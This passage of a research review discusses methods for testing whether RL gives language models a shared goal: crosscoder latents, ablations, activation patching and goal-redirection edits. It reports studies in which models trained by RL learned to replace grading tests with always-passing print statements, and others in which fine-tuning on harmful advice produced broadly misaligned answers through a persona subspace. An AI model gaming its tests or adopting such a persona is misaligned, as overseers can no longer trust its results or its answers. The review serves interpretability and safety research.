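Counting the crosscoder latents on each task whose relative decoder norm is far from one half can miss changes caused by RL. A decoder norm is one number per model for all text, but RL may change how strongly a model uses a direction only at particular moments. If a latent fires with strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and RL doubles its strength on the 20 tokens just before a decision, its average contribution grows by 2%, which moves the relative decoder norm from 0.5 to about 0.505. Averaging $\delta$ over those 20 tokens would show that the latent's strength had doubled.

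A study of reward hacking shows that directions can stay stable while behaviour changes completely. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B by RL on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that graded their code. The models' first attempts to cheat mostly failed because they wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. They went back to solving the problems honestly, received little reward, and then learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass. By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of new problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. Copies trained without access to the tests cheated on only 2.5% and 1.9% when later given access.

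Wu and Tang looked for directions representing three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and being aware of evaluation. For each concept, they used 60 pairs of sentences that differed in that concept and as little else as possible, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. They did this separately in the original model, the honest copy and the cheating copy. Each direction in the trained copies had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the matching direction in the original, so the directions in the honest and cheating copies had a similarity of at least 0.96 with each other. Comparing these directions would therefore show almost no difference between a model that nearly always cheats and one that hardly ever does.

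The models' use of the shortcut direction, by contrast, changed a great deal. Average activation along it rose with the rate of cheating and stayed level in the honest runs. The direction separated cheating attempts from others with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57.

The stability may not extend to how the model represents shortcuts in code, because the sentence pairs had nothing to do with programming and RL on programming may barely affect how a model represents them. The rise in activation may also come partly from the text, because a cheating attempt contains a rewritten test that the original model might also represent as a shortcut. Running the original model over the same attempts would show how much of the rise comes from the change in weights.

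### Choices that make sharing look larger

Some ways of choosing latents produce overlap by themselves. Shi and colleagues used a cut-off of a fifth of the highest score, so the length of each list depended on a single extreme latent. Longer lists overlap more by chance: with 500 candidates, lists of 50 share 10% of their entries on average, and lists of 200 share 40%. Their 80% overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the list lengths. Reporting the result for several values of $k$ is safer than reporting it for one.

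Selecting questions that RL turned from wrong to right, as they did, is also risky because answers can change by luck. On the 29 problems that Du and colleagues' model newly solved after RL, the original model succeeded on 23.5% of single random tries. Running the original model twice on problems like these would give a wrong answer followed by a right one on up to 18% of them, without any training. On those problems, latents for having found a convincing answer would probably be more active in the second set of solutions, whatever the subject, and would look like a shared effect of RL. Measuring $\delta$ on all prompts, or on prompts chosen before training, avoids this problem.

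The position in the text where the researcher reads the activations matters just as much. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained classifiers to tell early RL checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from late ones, using activations on school arithmetic. The classifier scored 0.93 at the final answer token but was close to chance at the tokens of the intermediate steps. Comparing tasks only at the final token would therefore focus on the place where answers are most alike in form. However, their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the classifier couldn't detect earlier changes to the reasoning.

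Reading only the last token of the prompt would miss anything that a model builds temporarily while it writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) points out this limitation in its own study of small models trained by RL on tic-tac-toe. For the delivery tasks, the researcher should calculate $\delta$ separately at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning, and just before each decision.

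Latents that fire often tend to rank above rare ones. If a latent for punctuation fires on half of all tokens and its strength goes from 1.0 to 1.1, its average activation rises by 0.05. If a latent for the smaller firm fires on one token in a hundred and its strength doubles from 1 to 2, its average rises by only 0.01. The punctuation latent will rank higher on every task and add to the overlap. Dividing $\delta$ by its usual variation between control runs reduces this problem. The researcher can also calculate the overlap expected by chance by replacing each latent on a list with a random one that fires about as often.

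The last source of inflation is choosing latents and testing them on the same data. Some latents make each list by chance, and will look important for the same reason if they are tested on the same questions. When Shi and colleagues ablated their shared latents, the average damage was about a third smaller on the two tests they hadn't used to choose the latents, in both the 4B and the 7B model. Those tests differ in other ways too, so the reduction isn't a clean estimate of the bias, but it is in the expected direction.

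### Counting tasks, not prompts

A comparison may use thousands of prompts and latents, but the strength of evidence for sharing across tasks depends on the number of tasks. Nadaf applies the same principle to prompts, treating all answers to one prompt as a single observation because they resemble each other. The 28 task pairs in the delivery grid aren't independent either, since each task belongs to seven of them and one unusual training run can affect all seven.

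A permutation test accounts for this. For the delivery tasks, the researcher would calculate how much more sharing there is between tasks that reward the same firm than between tasks that reward different firms. The researcher would then repeatedly shuffle which firm each task rewards, recalculate the difference, and count how often it is at least as large as the difference under the real assignment.

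Eight tasks are barely enough, because they can be divided into two groups of four in only 35 ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/35, or about 0.03. Three of the other 34 divisions separate the tasks by other factors, one by format, one by skill and one by length. If each of these factors affects sharing more than the rewarded firm does, the p-value can't be lower than 4/35, or about 0.11, even if the goal has a real effect.

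The full set of 16 tasks allows a better test. It contains eight pairs that are identical except for the rewarded firm, so the researcher can swap the firms within each pair at random and leave format, skill and length unchanged. This gives 128 distinct assignments (reversing all eight pairs changes nothing) and a smallest p-value of about 0.008. Extra seeds make each measurement more precise but don't add tasks, so beyond the two or three seeds needed to estimate the ceiling, money is better spent on new tasks.

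With 16 tasks, the researcher can also hold out whole tasks when selecting latents. They would select latents whose change depends on the rewarded firm in seven of the eight pairs, using half of the prompts and one seed. They would then measure the same latents on the remaining pair, using the other half of the prompts and another seed. Repeating this with each pair held out shows whether the sharing extends to tasks not used in the selection or comes mostly from one or two similar tasks.

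## Which ablations show that a task depends on the shared latents?

The measure $C_{ij}$ compares how much an ablation harms different tasks, but researchers use several kinds of ablation, and these can give different answers. Suppose latent $k$ fires with strength $f_k(x)$ and adds that much of its direction $d_k$, a vector of length 1, to the residual stream $x$. To give the latent another strength $v$, the researcher adds the difference:

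$$x' = x + \big(v - f_k(x)\big)\,d_k$$

The rest of the residual stream stays unchanged, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which can matter a lot. Minder and colleagues ran base activations through a chat model's later layers. Swapping in the chat model's values for all the latents closed 59% of the gap in predictions over full responses, but swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more.

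The main ablations differ in what they replace the latent with. In this invented example, the latent fires with strength 5 at some token in the RL model, 3 at the same token in the base model, and 1 on average. Other latents with similar directions add 1.5 along $d_k$, for a total of 6.5 along that direction.

| Method | Total along $d_k$ afterwards | What the damage reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Set the latent to zero | 1.5 | Everything the latent does here, including what it did before RL |
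| Set it to its mean | 2.5 | What it does here beyond its usual level |
| Set it to its base-model value | 4.5 | What changed between the base model and the RL model |
| Project the direction out | 0 | Everything along the direction, whichever latents put it there |

Replacing a latent's value with its value in the base model best fits a question about RL, because it shows what the trained model would do if the latent still responded to the text as it did before training. Shi and colleagues set their latents to zero, which also removed whatever those latents did before training. Replacement requires running both models on identical text. When the trained model generates an answer, the base model has to process all the text so far before each new token, which roughly doubles the computation.

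Like a checkpoint diff, base replacement will miss a goal that existed before RL, so it helps to report the effect of zeroing too. If zeroing a latent ruins performance on a task but base replacement has no effect, the task depends on the latent, but not on anything RL added to it. The researcher can also replace the latent's value with its value from a control run, such as the random-reward run, to find out what an informative reward added.

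A projection can remove several directions at once. With the directions of a shared subspace as the columns of $U$, as before, the projection is $x' = x - UU^\top x$. The equivalent of base replacement swaps in the base model's position within the subspace:

$$x' = x + UU^\top (x_{\text{base}} - x)$$

A further check sets every latent that RL changed to its base value, then restores only the shared latents to their values after RL. If scores recover on several tasks, the shared latents account for much of what RL added to performance on those tasks. Random sets of the same size, drawn from the other changed latents, should restore much less. Simply undoing an ablation at the same place tests only the software, because it must return the model exactly to normal.

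### Unnatural activations

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts false or contradictory information. Setting a latent for the smaller firm to zero just after the prompt has described that firm may insert the false information that the firm is absent, even though zero is the latent's usual value on most tokens.

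Li and Janson estimated how much damage comes from spoofing by searching for the constant value that harmed the model least. Any constant removes all the information a component carries about the input, so extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing.

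Interventions can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common methods often produce activations the model would not produce by itself. Some are harmless, but others trigger pathways that normal text never activates. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally until an intervention activated one. They then trained a search for directions that would switch a model's answer between "he" and "she". Where the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways.

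Measuring how far the altered activations lay from natural ones did not identify these cases, and on the pronoun task the simplest such measures did worse than chance. A better check is to limit later neurons to their ranges in normal runs and see whether the effect survives. This worked well when single neurons had left their range, but not reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successes that relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes relied on them in one type of search on verb agreement, so the check seems worth running on Qwen models.

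Base replacement sets a latent to the value it takes in the base model on the same text, which makes it safer than zeroing or strong steering. However, it mixes that old value with new activations everywhere else, a combination that may never occur in either model.

### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can also understate a latent's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this self-repair occurs across model sizes and families but is imperfect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the repair in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. When researchers removed ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits, and changes in other heads and layers accounted for 0.51 of that.

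*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for this compensation, which doesn't require the model to detect the damage or activate a backup. Some components always push against the signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. Suppose a latent adds 3 logits to the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. Without the latent, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the answer loses 2 logits instead of 3.

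Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied those neurons' signal by a dose $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later direction $r$, and found that it followed a nearly straight line:

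$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes without the signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The researchers had picked directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other directions.

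The practical lesson is to vary the size of an ablation. For the delivery tasks, the researcher could move each shared latent a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back to its base value:

$$f^{(\alpha)} = f_{\text{RL}} - \alpha\,(f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{base}})$$

In the example above, $\alpha = 1$ lowers the latent from 5 to 3, and setting it to zero is equivalent to $\alpha = 2.5$. At a token where the base value is 4.5, setting it to zero is equivalent to $\alpha = 10$. The equivalent $\alpha$ therefore varies by token, and zeroing often makes a much larger change than RL did. Increasing $\alpha$ to 1 in steps of 0.25 would show whether a score falls steadily or collapses at one point. A collapse might mean that the model is breaking down.

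Some real backups also look unimportant until the main components are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from ablating each one alone. This ranking separated eight known backup heads from the others with a score of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. If ablating the shared latents barely affects a task, the researcher should look for latents that became more important after the ablation, and ablate those too, before concluding that the task doesn't need the mechanism.

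### A matrix of effects

The core design proposed here is a table with a row for each set of latents removed and a column for each ability tested. The rows include the shared set, each task's own set excluding the shared latents, and many matched random sets, all of the same size. The columns include every delivery task and some abilities that RL did not train, such as general knowledge and grammar. Each cell shows the fall in score on the whole test, because selecting questions by the model's earlier answers creates ceiling and floor effects.

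A 3-by-3 corner of the table is enough to show the main patterns. The numbers are invented falls in score, in percentage points.

| Pattern | Latents removed | Task 1 | Task 4 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified mechanism | Shared set | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| | Task 1's own set | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| | Random set | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate heuristics | Shared set | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| | Task 1's own set | 30 | 3 | 2 |
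| | Random set | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| General damage | Shared set | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| | Task 1's own set | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| | Random set | 28 | 27 | 28 |

Either a unified mechanism or general damage could explain why removing the shared set has effects of 30 and 28 on tasks 1 and 4, so the experiment needs both the random sets and the general-knowledge test to distinguish them. If the shared set contained latents that every task uses, removing it would lower all three scores, while removing random sets would have little effect.

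In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a similar pattern. They identified the parts of five language models that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and school science. For most tasks, removing these parts hurt performance more than removing matched random parts. But when the parts were whole attention heads and layers, removing another task's parts hurt a task almost as much as removing its own. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on how they identified the parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 parts. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and three were attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start of the text, a common behavior unrelated to any particular task.

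Removing single neurons raised the difference to 27–29 points. Latents in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. Whether tasks appear to share a mechanism therefore depends on the size of the parts removed, and latents are a better choice than layers.

A large matrix might show blocks of tasks that share a mechanism, rather than one mechanism for all tasks or a separate one for each. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For every pair of tasks, they disabled the 0.1% of neurons most important for one and tested the model on the other. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. If the delivery tasks formed blocks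 by skill or format, the model would have several shared mechanisms, and probably none of them would be a unified goal.

To show that two tasks rely on separate mechanisms, the researcher needs a double dissociation, in which removing one set of latents harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. Failure to find one doesn't prove a single mechanism. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and scored the dissociation between two unrelated ones. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they removed individual units, 0.37 when they removed subspaces at right angles to each other, and 0.47 when the subspaces could lie at other angles. Removing units missed the separate mechanisms because they were spread over the same units, so it would be wise to repeat the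 delivery experiment's matrix with subspaces.

### One latent for tool use

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, by Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, is a rare attempt to isolate and control what RL added to a model. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call tools, such as a function for splitting lists. The researchers trained 48 crosscoders with different settings, 36 of which reserved some latents for each model. The main score was the share of responses that named a tool listed in the prompt.

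Replacing the RL model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised this score from 19% to 50.1% on average, and all 48 crosscoders improved it. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoders filter out noise. The right baseline for an ablation that works through a reconstruction is therefore the reconstruction without any ablation. An ablated model scoring 40% would look better than the original model, even though it scored worse than the reconstructed one.

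Shportko and colleagues then steered the RL model by multiplying one reserved latent's contribution by 32. On 40 prompts, the tool score rose by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). With an ordinary crosscoder, the best gain was 70 points and required steering 33 latents, though a single latent gave 47.5. These were the best results from many combinations of latents and steering strengths, and the researchers did not repeat them on new prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

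The latent seems to detect a template, since it fires on the markers around tool calls and responses and on standard text for parameters. In the paper's example, a prompt listed seven tools, and the RL model replied that the user's request was unclear. With steering, the model made up a request to split a list of numbers and wrote a well-formed call for it. The scoring counted this as a success. A model steered towards helping the user would have little reason to invent a request, so the example fits a push towards the tool-call format better than a push towards a goal.

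Shportko and colleagues infer that shared latents carry some of the ability to choose a tool, while producing the required format depends on latents specific to the RL model. When they passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, its tool score rose from 0% to 6.8% without any training. It named tools in ordinary prose but never produced the required format. The base model may already have had some ability to choose tools, since nobody tried to bring it out with a better prompt. Penalising the reserved latents cut the RL model's average gain, from 34.8 to 25.8 points in one group of crosscoders.

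Steering the latents reserved for the base model changed nothing at any strength, but the crosscoder's design guarantees this result because it sets those latents' directions in the RL model to zero. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the latent under study, and the researchers describe it as a check on their software. A matched random control would steer other, randomly chosen latents reserved for the RL model, with similar firing rates and strengths. The paper also reports no run with the latent under study switched off, so it's unknown whether the RL model needs it to call tools.

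### Three harmful fine-tunes

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) comes closer to the design proposed here, although it uses supervised fine-tuning instead of RL and attention heads instead of latents. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. All three became misaligned on unrelated questions, giving harmful but coherent answers 27–35% of the time.

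For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir found the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers to 50 prompts. They then put the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations in the harmful direction. The same three of the 368 heads were in the top five for every copy.

If each top five were a random draw, the expected number of heads common to all three would be $368 \times (5/368)^3 \approx 0.001$. But chance is too low a baseline here, as it was for changed weights, because all the copies started from the same model and the researchers computed the three directions from the same answers, which the medical copy had written. The same heads might also rank highly after harmless training. The researchers could have tested this with a fourth copy, trained on good medical advice, but the paper doesn't give its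 ranking.

The ablation replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model on the same text. The controls for each copy were ten random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer as the top five. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated harmful and coherent.

| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
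|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Ablating the top five heads reduced misbehaviour more than ablating any random set in all three copies, and the answers were no less coherent. Accuracy on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one question. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour depended on these heads, especially in the finance and sports copies. However, the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. With ten random sets, an ordinary set of heads would have a one-in-eleven chance of coming first in any one copy, so a new experiment should use a hundred or more random sets.

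In the copy trained on good medical advice, replacing the medical copy's five heads barely changed its preference between harmful and harmless answers (from −0.151 to −0.147), so the replacement doesn't push every model towards harmless answers. But this copy had no misalignment to remove, so we can't conclude from this result that the heads contribute only to misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the three shared heads' outputs between copies. They measured the preference $S$ for a harmful answer over a harmless one and calculated how much of the target's own effect a donor's heads restored:

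$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{S_{\text{donor heads}} - S_{\text{base heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{base heads}}}$$

For example, the finance copy had an average preference of 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's heads, and −0.037 with the medical copy's heads. The medical heads restored 0.070 of the 0.120 difference, or 58%. Averaging the ratios for individual prompts instead gives 59%, and this average ranged from 59% to 119% across the six pairs of copies.

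The heads seem at least partly interchangeable, but the evidence is weaker than for the ablation. It covers the same nine prompts and uses fixed answers instead of ones the models wrote. On one prompt, all three copies favoured the harmful answer more when given the original model's heads. Transplanting heads from the copy trained on good advice would be a useful extra control. If those heads restored as much, the effect would have little to do with harmfulness. The results also don't show that training changed these heads, because changes in earlier layers could have altered their outputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that moving activations between models locates where a behaviour takes effect, which may not be where the model learned it.

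### Necessity, sufficiency and transfer

Replacing the shared latents' values in the trained model with those from the base model tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Inserting the trained values into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour. The two results can differ even when a set of latents looks convincing. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), inserting a fine-tuned model's values for one interpretable part of its activations raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Inserting its values along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. If the shared latents recover much less performance than the same number of these directions, they probably miss most of what RL added.

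A failed insertion is harder to interpret because the latents may depend on changes in earlier layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests for such dependence by combining the early layers of a base or trained model with the late layers of either one. The late layers of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, raised its preferred next token by 3.4 logits when run after the base model's early layers and by 3.3 after its own. Across five instruction-tuned models, the late layers added an average of 0.8 logits after the base model's early layers, compared with 2.4 after their own. Before concluding that the shared latents are insufficient, a researcher should therefore try inserting them together with the RL model's earlier layers.

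In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether RL's changes to particular layers were necessary and sufficient for better reasoning in models that process images and text. Moving RL-trained layers into a supervised model improved its reasoning. Freezing the middle or late layers during RL removed most of the gains, while freezing the early layers mattered much less. These tests are too coarse to identify a goal, but they could show which layers to examine.

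Transferring latent values between runs tests whether the shared latents have the same function in models trained on different tasks. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by RL often keep part of their benefit when inserted into closely related models. For the delivery tasks, the researcher would run both models on task 4's prompts, put the task 1 model's values for the shared latents into the task 4 model, and calculate the same ratio as Haseeb and Tahir. The researcher would also use a random-reward model as a second donor, because some transfer may happen between any two copies of one base model.

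A latent could pass all three tests even if it is unrelated to a goal. Suppose RL on tasks 1 and 4 strengthened a latent that represents how much each option would cost the smaller firm. Both models would depend on it, inserting it would help the base model, and each model could use the other's values for it. But a model trained to ruin the smaller firm would also depend on this latent.

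## How can a shared goal be told from a shared skill, format or persona?

Changing what a latent represents is more informative than ablating it, because ablation can't distinguish a goal from a skill that opposite goals would both need, such as working out what each option would cost the smaller firm. Removing a skill should make the model fail, whereas changing the content of a goal should make it succeed at something else, and in the same way on every task.

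Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain why one would expect this. They name two properties that motivate most formal accounts of goals, though they don't offer them as a strict definition. First, a goal controls rational behaviour, meaning it steers an agent towards actions that make some outcome more likely. Second, it combines with other representations, especially knowledge about the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Habits lack this flexibility. Psychologists test for it by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal.

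A researcher can edit the model's goal, or keep the goal fixed and change what the model believes about how to achieve it. In both cases, the model's behaviour should change to match the new goal or belief.

### The redirection test

The redirection test proposed here edits the goal. It starts with one model trained on delivery tasks 1 and 4, which reward the smaller firm's success, and another trained on tasks 5 and 8, which reward the larger firm's. The researcher runs both models on task 1's prompts and measures the average difference between them in the latents whose change depended on which firm was rewarded. Adding that difference to the first model should make it favour the larger firm. The researcher then applies the same edit on task 4, which has a different format, skill and length.

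Each cell in the invented results below gives the percentages of decisions that were best for the smaller firm, for the larger firm, and for neither.

| What the edit did | Task 1 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited model) | 80 / 5 / 15 | 75 / 8 / 17 |
| Changed a shared goal | 7 / 78 / 15 | 10 / 70 / 20 |
| Changed a heuristic for task 1 | 7 / 78 / 15 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| Damaged a skill | 34 / 33 / 33 | 35 / 32 / 33 |

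To measure competence, let $L_t$ be the larger firm's earnings on task $t$'s prompts, as a share of the most it could have earned. The edited model should do nearly as well as the model that RL trained for that outcome, and much better than a model with a random edit of the same size:

$$\rho_t = \frac{L_t(\text{edited}) - L_t(\text{random edit})}{L_t(\text{trained for it}) - L_t(\text{random edit})}$$

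If the three scores are 0.80 for the edited model, 0.40 for the random edit and 0.90 for the trained model, $\rho_t$ is 0.8. A unified goal should redirect behaviour on every task, so the lowest $\rho_t$ matters more than the average.

The edit should use a fixed average rather than a token-by-token copy of the other model's activations, because just before a decision those activations may already contain the other model's answer. Copying them would then transfer the answer without changing the goal. The researcher should also include some problems where the same option is best for both firms. A change of goal should not affect those choices, while general disruption would alter some of them. Scores on general knowledge should also stay the same.

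The researcher also has to check the model's beliefs, because an edit to the cost latents could change those rather than the goal. Suppose the edit made these latents represent the cost to the larger firm. The model would then favour the larger firm competently on both tasks, but only because it had mixed up the costs. Asking the edited model which firm is smaller, and what each option would cost that firm, should expose the mistake, since a model whose goal has changed should still answer correctly. Two targets may also be too few, because a model could have two ready-made policies and a switch between them. The researcher could try a third target, using an edit taken from a model trained to keep the two firms' earnings equal.

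### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

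About halfway through the network, 128 channels of activations each form a 16 × 16 map of the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When they set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the cheese.

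Editing the channels gave only partial control over the network's route. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese. It was also harder to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top-right corner, as expected if going to the corner was a competing goal.

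In effect, the edit made the network represent the cheese as being in the wrong place, and this network can't answer questions about what it represents. The experiment shows that editing one small representation can change the network's target without damaging its ability to find a route there. It doesn't show that a network would use the same representation on different tasks, because this network had only one task.

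The later paper *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained probes to read an RL agent's plan for its own moves and for the boxes it pushes, then added the probes' directions to the agent's activations. The agent formed a different plan and followed it over whole episodes. In the terms used here, the edit changed the means rather than the goal, so behaviour that differs for a whole episode isn't enough to show that an edit has changed the agent's goal.

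Editing a language model has proved harder. Arghal and colleagues could read the position of the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, usually to within two squares. They then paired each maze with a version in which the goal or the agent had moved, so that no move was best in both, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying them at any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but copying them at all layers did. In control pairs, where both mazes had the same best move, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

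The all-layer result shows less than it seems to, because copying every layer at the tokens that describe the maze replaces nearly everything the model knows about the maze, and copying every layer just before the answer may just copy the answer. The single-layer result is still a useful warning. A model can represent a goal in a form that researchers can read but can't change by editing one layer, so a failed edit at one layer is weak evidence that a model has no goal.

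### How much of the sharing is style, topic or format?

Before attempting redirection, a researcher can use the containment test to estimate how much of the shared subspace could reflect something other than a shared goal. The test builds a subspace for each rival explanation from matched contrasts, then measures how much of the shared subspace lies inside it. For the delivery tasks, one contrast could present the same contracts in prose and in a table, another could pose the same decision for a delivery firm and for a school, and a third could pair careful and careless work on the same problem.

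This test can follow Nadaf's method. His persona subspaces, described earlier, contrast a reckless speaker with a careful one in medicine, finance, sports and code. Their average overlap was 657 times the chance level, and all six pairs of domains fell between 0.479 and 0.545, so the average did not depend on any one pair. A single core captured 89–94% of each domain's subspace. He built the style and topic subspaces in the same way, with 12 pairs of descriptions for each kind of contrast, so that none would look broader just because its prompts were more varied.

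About 18% of the persona core overlapped with the style core and 10% with the topic core, both below the 30% limit Nadaf had set in advance. But the overlap with style was more than a hundred times what chance would produce, so the persona core does have a stylistic component.

Testing each rival separately can miss a shared direction that is a combination of several rivals. Suppose the shared direction is $(0, 1)$, the style direction is $(1, 0)$ and the topic direction is $(0.9, 0.44)$. The shared direction has a squared cosine of 0 with style and only 0.19 with topic, but it lies entirely in the plane that style and topic span. The researcher should therefore also measure containment in the combined span of all the rival subspaces. A low score would rule out only the rivals included in the test. Nadaf's persona core, for example, passes the test for style and topic, but that does not show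 it is a goal.

### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf fixed the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested whether it causes the broad misalignment that such training produces. The table shows how four interventions affected the share of answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent.

| Intervention on the persona subspace | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% fell to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
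| Added to the original model in rising doses | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | No rise with a random vector |
| Removed from the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without the filter |
| Removed as the fine-tuned model writes | Misalignment fell by 36.0% of its level | Rose by 1.6% with a random subspace removed |

The two activation results, during and before fine-tuning, are strong because a random edit that damaged the model would not produce them. With the subspace removed, the model gave no misaligned answers on any of the 83 groups of questions, and its answers became more coherent. At the highest dose listed, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions, and at least 98% of its answers were coherent.

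Filtering the weight updates, by contrast, did nothing. Fine-tuning can apparently make a model use a subspace more without writing weights along it, for instance by changing what activates it. A researcher who looked for a shared goal only in the weights could miss one for the same reason. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the filtered runs only two.)

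When Nadaf removed the subspace from activations, the model's score on the narrow behaviour it was being trained for fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although he had required it to stay within five points. He points out that this score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made all the answers better would lower it. But the intervention may also have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character at all. Nadaf didn't run the test that would show whether the model had lost a disposition or an ability, which is the distinction the redirection test is meant to make.

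The random-subspace control was also incomplete. The random subspace had as many directions as the persona subspace but may have accounted for much less of the model's activity. In a related experiment, fine-tuning on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of harmful answers by 128.2 nats (natural-log units), but fine-tuning on harmless data from four domains raised it by 115.2. Most of the increase was therefore unrelated to bad advice, and without the harmless-data control, an experimenter would have attributed all of it to the persona.

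These results all come from supervised fine-tuning of one model and may not carry over to RL. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* contrasts the strong effects of supervised training on insecure code with mixed results after RL, where a study of Anthropic's production environments found broad misalignment but other attempts have been less consistent.

### Does a persona count as a goal?

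Nadaf interprets the subspace as the model's representation of who is writing. An author has goals, a tone, opinions and a level of skill, so a persona is broader than a goal. As with the toxic persona described earlier, the model might pursue the character's goals or only imitate the character's behavior.

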